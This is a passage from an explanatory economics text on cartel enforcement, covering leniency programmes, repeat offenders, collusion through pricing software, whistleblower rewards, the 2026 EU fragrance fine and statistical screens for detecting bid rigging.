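Cartel members that also compete in other markets can punish a disloyal partner there, as the FREE Policy Brief's *The Issue of Repeat Cartel Offences* points out. If firm A confesses to fixing the price of one product, firm B might start a price war over another or report a second cartel to which both belong. Marvão (2014), in *Heterogeneous Penalties and Private Information*, counts later punishment by other firms among the costs of a conviction, along with legal fees and damages.

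Such a threat can keep a cartel silent even after an investigation begins. In the earlier two-firm game, both firms confessed once the chance of conviction reached 50 per cent, because mutual silence would have cost each 20. But if B could make A lose more than 20 in another market, A would again prefer silence, provided it trusted B to stay silent too.

The threat has to grow with the probability of conviction. When that probability is 90 per cent, mutual silence costs each firm 60, so B would have to threaten A with a loss greater than 60. The threat is also of little use if A expects B to confess, because staying silent alone would cost A 100 and B would have little reason to punish A for confessing too.

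B may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. A price war would reduce its profits, and reporting the second cartel would expose it to damages. A can also report the second cartel first and, in the United States, claim Amnesty Plus. Zhou found that an investigation prompts leniency applications in the members' other markets, which suggests that shared exposure can bring down several cartels at once. There is less evidence that members make such threats. The Commission's summary of the organic peroxides case describes penalties for exceeding a market share, but none for confessing.

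### Colluding, confessing and starting again

Cartel members might also agree to confess together. Chen and Rey showed that this can be profitable. *The Effectiveness of Leniency Programs when Firms choose the Degree of Collusion* (Emons, 2020) extended the idea to firms that choose how many of their markets to collude in. Colluding in more markets raises profit, but it also raises the fine and the chance that an investigation will succeed.

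In Emons's model, two firms under investigation can either stay silent and keep colluding, or stop, confess together and resume colluding in the next period. If they confess, each has an even chance of being first and receiving immunity.

Suppose two firms can each earn 30 per period by colluding in every market and would then each face a fine of 100. Suppose also that an investigation's chance of success equals the share of markets in which they collude, and that both are patient enough not to cheat. The table shows the share of markets they would choose and each firm's expected profit per period.

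| Chance of an investigation | Markets, if silent | Profit, if silent | Markets, if they plan to confess | Profit, if they plan to confess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 20 | 100% | 22 |
| 20% | 75% | 11 | 100% | 14 |
| 30% | 50% | 7.5 | 100% | 6 |

With a 10 per cent chance of an investigation, firms that plan to confess earn 30 in nine periods out of ten and lose an average of 50 in the tenth. They collude in every market because confessing makes conviction certain if they are investigated, so colluding in fewer markets would not reduce their risk of conviction. When the chance is 20 per cent, leniency therefore increases collusion from 75 per cent of markets to all of them. Above about 27 per cent, the firms prefer not to confess, and they collude less as investigations become more likely. They never stop completely, because a very small cartel risks only a small fine and is unlikely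 to be convicted.

Leniency is more effective against impatient firms, which are most tempted to cheat and confess once an investigation has begun and a fine is much more likely. Emons therefore found that offering immunity during an investigation deters these firms better than offering it only beforehand. It may only let patient firms plan to confess.

These results, like Chen and Rey's, depend on the cartel restarting easily. Emons assumed that the fine would not rise for a second offence and left out customers' claims for damages. In the organic peroxides case, however, the Commission raised the fines of previous offenders by 50 per cent.

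Some companies have used leniency often enough to arouse suspicion. According to the FREE Policy Brief, the Commission convicted Akzo in nine cartel cases, but granted it immunity in three and reduced its fine in four others. Arkema, formerly Atofina, took part in six of the same cartels. The Japanese company Sumitomo was convicted in seven cases and had itself reported five of the cartels, all involving car wiring. Repeat offenders also appear to receive larger fine reductions in the EU, perhaps because they have learned how to use the system.

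Repeat offenders may confess first without having planned to. In Marvão's model, the firm that expects the largest fine gains the most from confessing, and repeat offenders can expect larger fines. A company that discovers one cartel may also look for others and report them all at once, which could explain Sumitomo's record. Planned confession would require the same firms to confess, restart their cartel and confess again, and none of these records shows that.

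### Do firms or industries reoffend?

Estimates of repeat offending differ widely. Connor identified 389 recidivists worldwide between 1990 and 2009, or 18.4 per cent of the firms involved in 648 international cartel cases. Werden, Hammond and Barnett replied in 2011 that the United States had fined no repeat offenders since 1999. The FREE Policy Brief attributes most of the difference to how each side treated cartel members that later merged, though Hammond had an interest in his conclusion because he had spent years promoting the leniency programme.

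The number of repeat offenders also depends on how the term is defined. Of 510 cartel members that the Commission fined between 1998 and 2014, 89 were fined for more than one cartel. Only ten had started a cartel after an investigation into another, and five had started one after being fined. US data for 1961 to 2013 contain 113 firms with more than one offence, but only 14 that started a cartel after an investigation.

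The strictest definition is useful for asking whether punished firms form new cartels, but it misses firms that are punished for one cartel and carry on with another. Atofina, for example, joined the organic peroxides cartel in 1971 and remained in it until 1999. The Commission had punished it in four other cartels, beginning in 1984. Atofina stayed in the peroxides cartel for 15 years after that first fine, but the strict definition leaves this out because it had joined before the fine.

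Every count also misses firms that reoffended without being caught. If authorities caught only a quarter of reoffenders, the five European recidivists would imply a total of about 20, or 4 per cent of the firms fined. This is still well below Connor's figure, though firms fined near the end of the period had little time to reoffend.

In some industries, collusion recurs with different participants. US authorities have often found local cartels in ready-mix concrete and petrol retailing, but not necessarily among the same firms. In Europe, none of the 83 convicted members of transport and storage cartels was a repeat offender. By contrast, U.S. Steel took part in six cartels between 1948 and 1969, with different partners and in different steel products.

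Some cartels form because a company's managers expect their staff to collude, and an authority can punish those managers or bar them from similar jobs. Others form because the structure of an industry makes collusion easy. New managers may then collude too, so the authority may do better to screen the industry's prices and examine mergers between former cartel members. An EU study found that the European Commission had investigated only 29 per cent of such mergers.

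### Conversation without an explicit agreement

A firm that wants leniency has to bring evidence, and it may have none if competitors never say anything explicit. Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2021), in *The Leniency Rule Revisited*, tested whether innocent-looking conversation weakens leniency. In most earlier experiments, subjects either exchanged only prices or had to vote before they could talk, and any conversation then counted as a cartel.

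The researchers placed participants in groups of four in laboratories in Potsdam and Berlin. Three played competing firms and the fourth played the competition authority. Each group played at least 25 rounds, and from the second round on, the firms could chat freely for a minute before setting their prices. The competitive price, the most profitable joint price and the two chances to report matched those in the experiment by Bigoni and colleagues. In each round, if nobody reported, there was a 10 per cent chance of an inspection.

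In an inspection, the participant playing the authority read the chats and prices. They then decided how long any cartel had lasted and whether to take none, half or all of each firm's cartel profits. The researchers paid this participant for each decision that matched a competition lawyer's later judgment. The first firm to report paid no fine in 27 groups, while reporting brought no such benefit in the other 23.

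In the experiment, leniency made no significant difference to the number of cartels or to average prices. In pretests in a similar market, by contrast, cartels were active in about 26 per cent of rounds with leniency and 87 per cent without it. The chats were also surprisingly similar under both rules, so leniency does not seem to have made participants choose their words more carefully. Innocent conversation may have helped them trust one another.

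Andres and colleagues changed several features of earlier experiments at once and did not attribute their result to any single one. They calculated that a sample of about this size could reliably detect a large effect but had only an even chance of detecting a moderate one. Participants also could not report after an inspection had begun, as many real firms do. The experiment is therefore a reason to doubt the strong effects found in earlier studies, but it does not show that leniency fails whenever competitors can talk.

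### Shared pricing software

Competitors that use the same software to set their prices may not need to talk to each other. Lawyers compare such an arrangement to a wheel, in which the software company is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. AC-Treuhand was the hub of cartels whose members had plainly made an agreement, but in cases about pricing software the parties usually dispute whether the competitors agreed to anything among themselves.

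RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department alleged that the software used competing landlords' private data and included features that limited rent cuts. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using this data to recommend rents. It could still train its models on private data, but only if the data were at least 12 months old. It would also have to accept a monitor and help the government's case against the landlords.

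By July 2026 four large landlords had also agreed to settle with the Justice Department. Fortune (2025) reported that one of them, Greystar, had separately agreed to pay $50 million to settle a class action and $7 million to settle a suit by nine states. The government alleged that landlords had also spoken to one another about rents and the software's settings. If so, the software only supplemented the direct communication of a more traditional cartel.

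Guests of Atlantic City casino hotels brought a case that depends more heavily on the software. They alleged that the hotels continuously sent private prices and occupancy figures to a program called Rainmaker, which used them to recommend each hotel's room rates. The hotels could override the recommendations but accepted 90 per cent of them. The software's owner, Cendyn, allegedly scored each hotel on how often it refused. These scores would let Cendyn see directly which hotels were departing from the recommended rates, while members of an ordinary cartel have to work out for themselves who is undercutting the agreed price.

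The guests also claimed that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 but charged 25 per cent more for them. This was odd because casinos normally want full hotels, since guests gamble. A trial judge dismissed the case for lack of a rim, meaning an agreement among the hotels themselves, noting that they had adopted the software over 14 years and could still set their own prices. In July 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed the dismissal in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc* (2026). The judges found it plausible that the hotels had agreed to fix prices through the software, even if they had never communicated directly.

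In 2025 another appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels' use of the same software. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that the Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim on appeal that the hotels agreed with one another, and had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's private data to advise another. The Atlantic City ruling also only allows the case to proceed. The guests still have to prove their allegations, and a criminal prosecutor would have to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

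Glad argued in *Old Crime, New Code* that software makes collusion easier to detect. Automated bids and changes to a program's settings leave records, and more people can see the arrangement. Only a few executives may know about a traditional cartel, but engineers, data scientists, product managers and sales staff all work on pricing software. Glad said that "any of them can be our first call".

When competitors coordinate through pricing software, more people may be able to report it, but each may know less, and Morrison Foerster notes that no single employee may understand the whole arrangement. An engineer may know that the software combines competitors' data without knowing whether the competitors understood this and agreed to follow its prices. Many uses of pricing software are also legal, so an employee who sees the data may not suspect an offence. The same uncertainty may weaken leniency,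 because a company that thinks it has only bought software has no reason to confess to a cartel.

### The cartels that remain

Cartels that survive leniency may be harder to catch even if none has changed its methods, because leniency may have eliminated the more careless ones. Suppose that 60 careless cartels each have a 20 per cent chance of being caught in a year, and 40 careful ones each have a 5 per cent chance. On average, the authority will catch 14 of the 100. If leniency then eliminates 50 of the careless cartels, the authority will catch four of the remaining 50, and the detection rate will fall from 14 to 8 per cent. A falling detection rate therefore does not by itself show that cartels have learned to hide.

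The cartels that survive leniency and investigations may be few but unusually harmful to their customers. In Emons's model, leniency does not tempt patient firms to betray one another, and frequent investigations leave small cartels that are harder to convict. In an experiment by Bigoni and colleagues, the cartels that formed despite leniency and a large fine charged unusually high prices.

Researchers would have to follow the same cartels before and after a reform to separate this selection from real adaptation. The organic peroxides cartel operated for more than three years after EU leniency began. It had moved its records to Zurich before then, and the Commission's summary mentions no change in its methods during those years.

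## Why did leniency applications fall, and what have authorities added?

Cartel members confess less often than they did ten years ago. Between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications fell by 58 per cent in OECD countries and by 65 per cent across the 51 jurisdictions for which Lapenta had complete figures. Among jurisdictions that received applications, 82 per cent had fewer in 2021 than in 2015.

Applications then partly recovered. The table shows the OECD's yearly changes, which exclude the United States, and the resulting level of applications, with 2015 set to 100.

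| Year | Change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | – | 100 |
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

Leniency applications fell most in 2020, when the pandemic began, although they had already fallen by a third by then. By 2023 they had recovered about two-thirds of the decline, but in 2024 they were still more than a third below their 2015 level.

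These totals are a poor measure of how well leniency works. They include firms that apply second or later, and count an international cartel again in every country where a member applies. If three members of one cartel each apply in ten countries, they produce 30 applications. A few authorities also account for much of the total. Six OECD jurisdictions received more than 100 applications each between 2015 and 2021, while 70 per cent received fewer than 50. One application with good evidence may also help an authority more than several without it.

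### Fewer cartels, or fewer confessions?

The most welcome explanation is that leniency and heavy fines have discouraged cartels. Authorities imposed some of their largest fines between 2016 and 2018, including those on Europe's truck makers, and applications later fell proportionally more than cartel decisions did. But Lapenta cites European and US studies suggesting that the share of cartels that go undetected has been high and fairly stable for decades. It is also hard to see why applications rose by 58 per cent in 2023 if firms had stopped forming cartels after 2016.

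Many lawyers attribute the fall in leniency applications to customers' claims for damages. A firm with immunity pays no fine, but it still owes compensation. Because it seldom appeals, the decision against it becomes final before the decisions against the other cartel members, so customers may sue it first. EU law limits this risk by normally making the firm liable only to its own direct and indirect customers, and by barring courts from ordering disclosure of its leniency statement.

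Damages can make firms much less willing to confess. In the earlier two-firm game, a firm whose partner stayed silent did better by confessing once the chance of conviction passed 30 per cent. If every firm that confesses or is convicted also owes its customers 30, confessing costs 30 instead of nothing, while staying silent earns 30 but risks a payment of 130. Confessing is then better only when the chance of conviction is above 46 per cent. Damages also make cartels less profitable, so fewer may form.

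The evidence that damages suits reduce leniency applications is mixed. Lapenta studied nine EU countries that had recently made it easier for victims to sue. Applications declined afterwards in most of them, but in some the decline had begun earlier, and in others applications later rose. The United States had a similar decline without changing its rules on damages. In a laboratory experiment, Bodnar and colleagues (2021) found that applications fell when victims could sue, but the difference was not statistically significant. Suits can help an authority if victims bring them without waiting for its decision, because they give cartel members another reason to fear exposure.

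Applying is also more burdensome than it used to be. A firm has to search old files, interview people who may have left, and often repeat the process in several countries. Its confession in one country can start an investigation in another, as happened to members of a cartel in Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru. Immunity under competition law doesn't cover other offences. UBS had immunity from a cartel fine but still paid financial regulators in the United States and Britain over the same affair. Yet in a survey from 2019–20, only 17 per cent of practitioners and 13 per cent of regulators named the burden of applying and cooperating as the main reason for the decline.

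Some authorities have made applying easier. The European Commission lets firms submit statements online and has appointed an officer to advise possible applicants informally. A firm that applies to the Commission can also file a short summary with national authorities in the EU, which protects its place in the queue if the Commission does not pursue the case. No similar arrangement exists outside the EU for worldwide cartels, although the OECD has proposed a single marker that would hold a firm's place in every country, modelled on international patent applications.

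Generous settlements may discourage leniency applications, because a firm that expects a discount for settling can wait to see how strong the authority's case is before deciding whether to cooperate. About 40 per cent of cartel investigations in OECD countries ended in settlements between 2017 and 2021.

### When confessions crowd out investigations

Authorities may also have come to rely too much on confessions. Harrington and Chang (2015) showed in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer Cartels?* how this could leave a country with more cartels than before it introduced leniency.

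In their model, cartels form by chance and collapse when a boom makes cheating too tempting. The authority hears of a share *q* of cartels from customers and other outsiders, investigates a share *r* of those, and wins a share *s* of its investigations. A cartel's chance of conviction without a confession is therefore *q* × *r* × *s*. The authority has limited staff, so *s* falls as its workload grows. With full immunity available, cartel members race to confess as soon as their cartel collapses, but not before. Each leniency case takes a fraction λ of the work of an ordinary one.

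Suppose 100 cartels are operating and ten collapse this year. The authority hears of 20 per cent of the 100 and investigates them all, so without leniency it has 20 cases, two of which involve collapsed cartels. If it wins 60 per cent of these cases, it convicts 12 cartels and shuts down about 11 that were still active.

With leniency, all ten collapsed cartels confess, and the authority still learns of 18 of the 90 active ones. If a leniency case takes 80 per cent of the usual work, the workload rises from 20 ordinary cases to the equivalent of 26. If the chance of winning the other cases falls in proportion, to 46 per cent, the authority shuts down only about eight active cartels. Its convictions still rise from 12 to 18 because it wins all ten leniency cases, so an outsider who counted convictions would conclude that enforcement had improved.

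The crowding out depends on how λ compares with *q* × *r*. In the example, ten leniency cases replace two ordinary ones, so they add to the workload if each takes more than 20 per cent of the effort of an ordinary case. But leniency also raises the chance that a collapsed cartel is punished from 12 to 100 per cent. If fines are high, this may deter enough cartels from forming to make up for the lost investigations. Harrington and Chang proved that if fines are low enough and λ is greater than *q* × *r*, leniency increases the number of cartels, however many ordinary cases the authority chooses to pursue.

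They also proved that leniency reduces the number of cartels if leniency cases take little enough work, or if the authority was catching hardly any cartels before. In the first case, the authority's other work can even become stronger, because fewer cartels form and it has fewer ordinary cases to spread its staff across.

Leniency may also affect fragile and stable cartels differently. It harms fragile cartels because their members expect the cartel to collapse and someone to confess. Members of stable cartels seldom face that danger and mainly fear an investigation, so these cartels may last longer if investigations become less effective. This is a serious problem if stable cartels also overcharge customers the longest.

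Some facts support the model's assumptions. Zhou told Harrington and Chang that a firm had applied before the cartel ended in only 13 of 110 European cases with a leniency recipient. In 2007 the Commission had about 60 cartel staff for some 50 cases, and its former chief economist thought leniency cases took as long as others. Some countries also had low maximum fines, such as $25 million per firm in Chile, where prosecutors were pursuing a suspected chicken cartel in a market worth about $1 billion a year. But nobody has shown that leniency has increased the number of cartels anywhere. Harrington and Chang suggested checking whether the longest-lived cartels last longer after a reform while the shortest-lived ones break up sooner, but warned that data on discovered cartels could distort the result.

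The model explains the fall in applications less well. If leniency cases had been taking up staff time, having fewer of them should have freed staff for other investigations. Instead, the number of cartel investigations fell by around a third from its level early in the decade. Authorities' budgets grew over the same period, but they were also deciding over 20 per cent more mergers than in 2015 and spending more time on studies of digital markets.

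A fall in investigations, whatever its cause, would make firms less willing to confess. In 2020, dawn raids fell by 64 per cent and leniency applications fell by 46 per cent. Raids more than doubled in 2021, and applications rose for the next three years. The pandemic disrupted companies as well as authorities, so the timing doesn't prove that raids drive confessions. Still, this explanation fits both the fall and the recovery, while deterrence and damages claims don't fit both. Damages claims may have made the effect larger, because a firm that must pay damages has to fear conviction more before it will confess.

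### Paying people who report cartels

Authorities have responded partly by appealing to individuals as well as companies. The United States has protected employees who report cartels from retaliation since 2020, and in July 2025 it began offering them rewards. The Antitrust Division had no reward fund of its own, so it joined with the US Postal Service, which can legally pay for information about offences that affect it. An informant whose original information leads to a criminal fine of at least $1 million can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the fine.

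The offence must therefore have some connection with the Postal Service, its revenue or its property. A narrow interpretation would exclude most cartels, but the first award suggests that officials interpret the requirement more broadly. In January 2026 an informant received $1 million in the case of EBLOCK, an online auction platform for used vehicles, which had agreed to pay a $3.28 million fine over bid rigging and fraud. An award of 15 to 30 per cent of that fine would be $492,000 to $984,000, so the informant received the maximum share, allowing for rounding.

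For someone who earned $150,000 a year, the award would replace less than seven years' pay before tax, which may not be enough if they can never work in the industry again. But the award grows with the fine. An informant in a case as large as ADM's, with a fine of $100 million, could receive $15–30 million. An informant would receive nothing if the fine were $900,000, so the programme gives employees little reason to report small local cartels.

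Britain's Competition and Markets Authority pays much less. In 2023 it raised its maximum reward from £100,000 to £250,000, which may still not make up for the loss of a career. It sets each payment at its discretion, so an employee can't work out a likely reward from the size of the case. It normally expects people who played an active part in a cartel to seek immunity instead of a reward.

South Korea has paid informants since 2005 and later capped rewards at 3 billion won, or roughly $2 million. In 2021 its Fair Trade Commission paid 1.75 billion won to an informant who had reported steelmakers for fixing the price of scrap metal. The fines came to about 300 billion won, so the informant received around 0.6 per cent of them. This was more than the EBLOCK informant received, but at the American rates of 15–30 per cent the reward would have been 45–90 billion won.

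Rewards for whistleblowers could make companies confess sooner, because a company can lose its automatic immunity if a manager reports the cartel first. In the two-firm game, rewards would stop both firms from staying silent if they raised the chance of conviction from 10 per cent to more than 30 per cent.

Rewards for employees who report cartels could also replace some company confessions. If an employee goes to the authority for a reward instead of reporting a suspicion inside the firm, the company may not learn of the problem until investigators arrive. The authority still discovers the cartel, perhaps months earlier, but it may get less evidence, since one employee seldom has access to everything a cooperating company can provide. The company may still qualify for immunity by the alternative route, or cooperate for a smaller fine.

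There is little evidence yet on which effect is larger, and a single American award is not enough to show it. Korea's experience suggests that rewards do not displace leniency. Korea had been paying informants for 12 years when the OECD's 2017 survey found that leniency accounted for about half of the country's detected cartel cases. But Korea's rewards are small compared with its fines. Much larger American payments might therefore have a different effect.

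### The fragrance case

On 25 November 2026 the European Commission fined Firmenich, Givaudan and International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF) a total of €471.9 million. The three companies make scents for perfumes, detergents and cosmetics. For four years they had exchanged information about their dealings with Unilever, a major customer of each, including planned price increases, negotiating tactics and a possible energy surcharge. They also agreed not to recruit one another's employees who served Unilever. Givaudan and IFF also shared information about other parts of their business.

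The Commission opened the case on its own initiative rather than in response to a leniency application, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slaps €471.9m fine on largest fragrance firms for cartel* (2026), although all three firms applied for leniency. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2023), a press release on the dawn raids, confirms that officials searched companies and an industry association in several countries on 7 March 2023 and sent other firms requests for information. The exchanges began in March 2019 and stopped only with those raids.

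The Commission can open an investigation itself after a tip from an employee, a customer or another authority, so its doing so here does not show where its suspicion came from. The three fined firms were probably not the source, since the first to report would normally have received immunity. The Brussels Times' *Commission fines perfume giants €471.9 million for price-fixing* (2026) reports that their fines were reduced by between 20 and 50 per cent for cooperating. Each firm received another 10 per cent reduction for settling.

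| Firm | Fine after reductions |
|---|---|
| Givaudan | €252.4 million |
| Firmenich | €137.7 million |
| IFF | €81.9 million |

Leniency therefore helped the Commission prove this case but apparently did not help it find the cartel. Harrington and Chang worry about cartels like this one. It had not collapsed, and its members had kept quiet for four years before an investigation ended it.

Givaudan would have saved at least €252.4 million by obtaining immunity before the raids, but immunity would not have covered its liabilities elsewhere. Britain fined the same companies £85 million in a parallel case, according to Premium Beauty News' *Competition*, and Swiss and US authorities also took part in the investigation. A confession would also have exposed Givaudan to claims for damages, which victims can now bring in national courts (Salvador, 2026, *EU fines fragrance suppliers €471.9 million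 over exchanges of pricing information*). These costs may have discouraged an early confession, but all three companies cooperated after the Commission's raids.

Employees could have reported the exchanges much earlier. Senior staff knew what their subordinates were doing, and from November 2021 some at Givaudan and IFF took part. The Commission accepts anonymous tips but does not pay for them. Britain offered rewards throughout those four years, but capped them at £100,000 until 2023.

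## How can bids reveal a rigged tender?

Even without a confession or complaint, an authority can look for cartels in public tender records. Officials usually write down each bidder's name and price when they open sealed bids, and investigators can study these lists without alerting the firms. The losing bids are especially useful because, in a rigged tender, the firms that submitted them did not want the job.

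### How rigging changes the bids

According to Imhof (2017), in *Simple Statistical Screens to Detect Bid Rigging*, every road builder in Ticino, a canton in southern Switzerland, belonged to a cartel that rigged every contract from January 1999 to March 2005. The firms had to attend a weekly meeting, where they chose the winner of each tender mainly by free capacity and distance to the site. The chosen firm revealed its price, and the firms then agreed on the winning bid and the cover bids. Any firm that had calculated a lower price had to raise it. When the cartel ended, prices dropped to 25–30 per cent below the official engineers' estimates.

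Cover bids change the pattern of bids in two ways. First, they leave a gap above the winning bid, because buyers also consider quality and timing and might otherwise choose a slightly more expensive firm. Witnesses in Swiss cases said the gap was usually 3 to 5 per cent. Second, cover bids tend to be close to one another. A firm submitting one does not want to look expensive and has little reason to spend time pricing a job it will not get, so it may add a little to the agreed winning price.

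Bid rotation is visible only over many tenders. The Ticino cartel did not pay members for losing, so each one needed a turn to win. Imhof rescaled the bids in each tender from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest and compared firms in pairs. When firms compete, two that both have low costs for a job should sometimes both bid low. During the cartel this hardly ever happened. Either one firm won and the other bid well above it, or both bid high. Every firm showed this pattern, so a lasting cost advantage at one firm could not explain it. After the cartel ended, the pairs were scattered across the whole range.

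### Two simple screens

Imhof, who works for the Swiss Competition Commission, used two screens that need only the bids themselves. The coefficient of variation measures how far apart all the bids are, relative to their average:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of all bids ÷ mean of all bids

The relative distance compares the winner's lead with the spread among the losers:

relative distance = (second-lowest bid − lowest bid) ÷ standard deviation of the losing bids

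Suppose four firms bid 100, 104, 109 and 115. The mean is 107, and the bids differ from it by −7, −3, 2 and 8. The squares of these differences add up to 126. Dividing by 3, one less than the number of bids, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 6.5. The coefficient of variation is therefore 6.1 per cent. The winning bid is 4 below the next lowest, and the three losing bids have a standard deviation of 5.5, so the relative distance is 4 divided by 5.5, or 0.73.

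Now suppose the bids are 100, 106, 107 and 108, the kind of pattern a cartel's cover bids would produce. The winning price is the same, but the coefficient of variation falls to 3.4 per cent because the bids are closer together. The losing bids have a standard deviation of only 1 and the winning bid is 6 below the next lowest, so the relative distance rises to 6.0.

Ticino's tenders changed in the same way when the cartel began and changed back when it ended. The table gives the average for each period.

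| Period | Coefficient of variation | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–1997 | 4.8% | 3.5 |
| 1998 (price war) | 9.6% | 1.3 |
| January 1999 to March 2005 (cartel) | 3.4% | 4.2 |
| April 2005 to 2006 | 8.9% | 0.8 |

Imhof thinks the firms probably rigged only some contracts in 1995–1997, which would explain why the figures for those years lie between the others.

Either screen can flag honest firms. Bids will be close together if the firms pay similar wages and buy the same materials at the same price. But similar costs are a poor explanation for the close bids during Ticino's cartel years. Twelve firms there jointly owned the two largest asphalt plants, and asphalt made up 50 to 80 per cent of the price of paving work, but the firms presumably still shared these plants after March 2005, when the coefficient of variation more than doubled.

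A winner may bid far below its rivals because it has an idle crew or a depot next to the site. A sudden change in the market can have the same effect. After the Ticino cartel ended, the winner still led by more than 5 per cent in five tenders, which Imhof attributes to the steep fall in prices. A lasting change across many tenders is therefore much better evidence of a cartel than one odd tender.

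Relative distance also depends on the number of bidders. Imhof treated a value above 1 as suspicious. Four evenly spaced bids give exactly 1, but three bids of 100, 105 and 110 give 1.4, and five evenly spaced bids give about 0.8. An authority that used the same threshold for every contract would therefore flag too many tenders with three bidders.

A careful cartel could avoid both screens by raising every bid by the same percentage. If the four firms in the first example each added 25 per cent to their honest bids, the buyer would pay 125 instead of 100, but the coefficient of variation would still be 6.1 per cent and the relative distance 0.73. Imhof argues that firms cannot do this freely, because the highest bids would exceed what the buyer considers possible. Yet Ticino's engineers had gradually raised their estimates to match the cartel's prices, so this limit may weaken the longer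 a cartel lasts. Harrington and Imhof argue in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* that a cartel can make itself harder to detect but cannot remove every sign of collusion, since it has to change prices to make a profit.

### Comparing bids with costs

If researchers know something about each firm's costs, they can check whether its bids rise with them. A road builder with a full order book or a long drive to the site has higher costs and should bid more. In 1993 the economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona tested this on 116 state paving contracts on Long Island, New York. They focused on the order of the losing bids, because a cartel may well choose its lowest-cost member to win but has less reason to rank the losers by cost. The order depended on distance and free capacity among honest firms but not among suspected cartel members.

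Porter and Zona later studied auctions in which Ohio school districts bought milk. Delivery costs more over longer distances, so a dairy should normally charge distant schools more. The dairies accused of collusion around Cincinnati bid lower far away than close to home, which is difficult to explain by costs. Near Cincinnati they were bidding against fellow cartel members, but in distant districts they faced real competitors.

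In both studies, Porter and Zona already knew which firms were under suspicion and could compare them with the rest. In 2003 Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye proposed two tests that an authority could run without knowing whom to suspect. Both tests start from a statistical estimate of how a firm's bids depend on its own and its rivals' distance from the site and free capacity.

The first test checks whether firms bid independently. Suppose the estimate predicts that firms A and B will bid 100 and 105 for a job, but each bids 3 more. This could be chance in one tender, but if over many tenders their bids usually miss the predictions in the same direction, or usually in opposite directions, the firms may be coordinating. They may also share a cost the researcher left out, such as the price charged by a common supplier.

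The second is a test of exchangeability. If A and B swapped costs, they should also swap bids, so each extra kilometre or unfinished contract should affect both firms' bids equally. A difference could mean that one firm is submitting cover bids or that one has cheaper lorries.

The Ticino cartel offered a rare chance to check these tests, because every pair of firms should have failed them. Imhof (2017), in *Econometric Tests to Detect Bid-rigging Cartels*, ran them on all pairs that had bid against each other at least five times.

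| Period | Pairs tested | Failed independence | Failed exchangeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel (1999–2003) | 133 | 15 (11%) | 42 (32%) |
| After the cartel | 47 | 7 (15%) | 4 (9%) |

About 5 per cent of pairs of honest bidders would fail each test by chance. The independence test flagged only slightly more than that during the cartel, and it flagged a larger share afterwards. The exchangeability test flagged more pairs during the cartel than afterwards, but it still missed two-thirds of the pairs.

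The independence test failed partly because two opposite patterns cancelled out. When one firm of a pair won, its bid was below the prediction and the other firm's was above it. When both submitted cover bids for a third firm, their bids tended to be either both above or both below the predictions. One pair bid in the same 62 tenders, and the prediction errors for their bids had almost no correlation overall (−0.06). But the correlation was 0.35 in the 50 tenders that both lost and −0.89 in the 12 that one of them won.

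Imhof then looked only at tenders won by one of the two firms in a pair, and 24 of 35 pairs, or 69 per cent, failed the independence test. This much higher rate may partly reflect how the tenders were chosen. An honest winner also tends to have bid lower than expected, so selecting tenders by who won can itself create a negative correlation. Imhof did not run this version of the test on the years after the cartel, so it is unclear how many honest pairs would have failed.

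The cartel's methods also made its bids look competitive. It favoured firms with free capacity near the site, which would often have won under competition, and it required members to be able to justify every item in a cover bid. As a result, even the cover bids rose with distance and with the amount of work a firm already had. Porter and Zona's approach might therefore not have worked well in Ticino either. These tests also need data on firms' current contracts, which an authority may not have and can hardly request without making the firms suspicious.

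### Missing bids close to the winner

Other researchers have looked for bidding patterns that competition could not produce, whatever the firms' costs. In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) examined about 7,100 auctions held by Japanese cities and 78,000 held by a national ministry. They calculated how far each bid was above or below the lowest rival bid, as a share of the reserve price (the most the buyer will pay). Losing bids were common a little above the winning bid but surprisingly rare immediately above it.

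A gap just above the winning bid is suspicious because a competing firm would raise its bid to take advantage of it. Suppose a firm bids 100 and has a 20 per cent chance of winning. If rivals seldom bid just above the winner, raising the bid to 101 might reduce the chance only to 19.9 per cent. Even if the work cost the firm nothing, its expected income would rise from 20 to about 20.1. If the work is costly, the firm gains slightly more because it avoids that cost in the few extra tenders it loses.

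A competing firm should keep raising its bid until raising it another 1 per cent would reduce its chance of winning by at least about 1 per cent. In parts of the Japanese data, a small increase would have barely reduced the chance of winning. A single winning bid well below the next lowest means little, since firms cannot predict their rivals' bids exactly. But over thousands of auctions, competing firms should have noticed that they could charge more.

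Cutting bids would often have been profitable too. Chassang and colleagues calculated that a 2 per cent cut would have increased a firm's chance of winning by 349 per cent in the city auctions and 307 per cent in the national ones, so it would have raised expected profit for any firm with a margin above about 2.7 per cent of its bid. Very thin margins could explain why firms did not cut their bids, but not why they did not raise them.

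Unlike Bajari and Ye's tests, the missing-bids test allows firms' costs to be different and related, and allows firms to know any amount about one another. Unequal costs or private information among competing firms therefore cannot explain a failed test. But the test assumes that winning a contract does not change a firm's later costs. A firm that expects to learn from a job might bid below the price that would maximise its profit on that job, and could fail the test without colluding.

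Other evidence suggests that collusion caused much of the gap. In the national auctions, the gap was much clearer among bids above 90 per cent of the reserve price than among those below 80 per cent, which fits with collusion because cartels aim to keep prices high. Japan's competition authority also investigated four groups of firms in the data, which made traffic signs, bridges, floodgates and prestressed concrete. After the investigations began, the gap disappeared in every group except the concrete firms, which at first denied the charges and seem to have continued colluding for some time.

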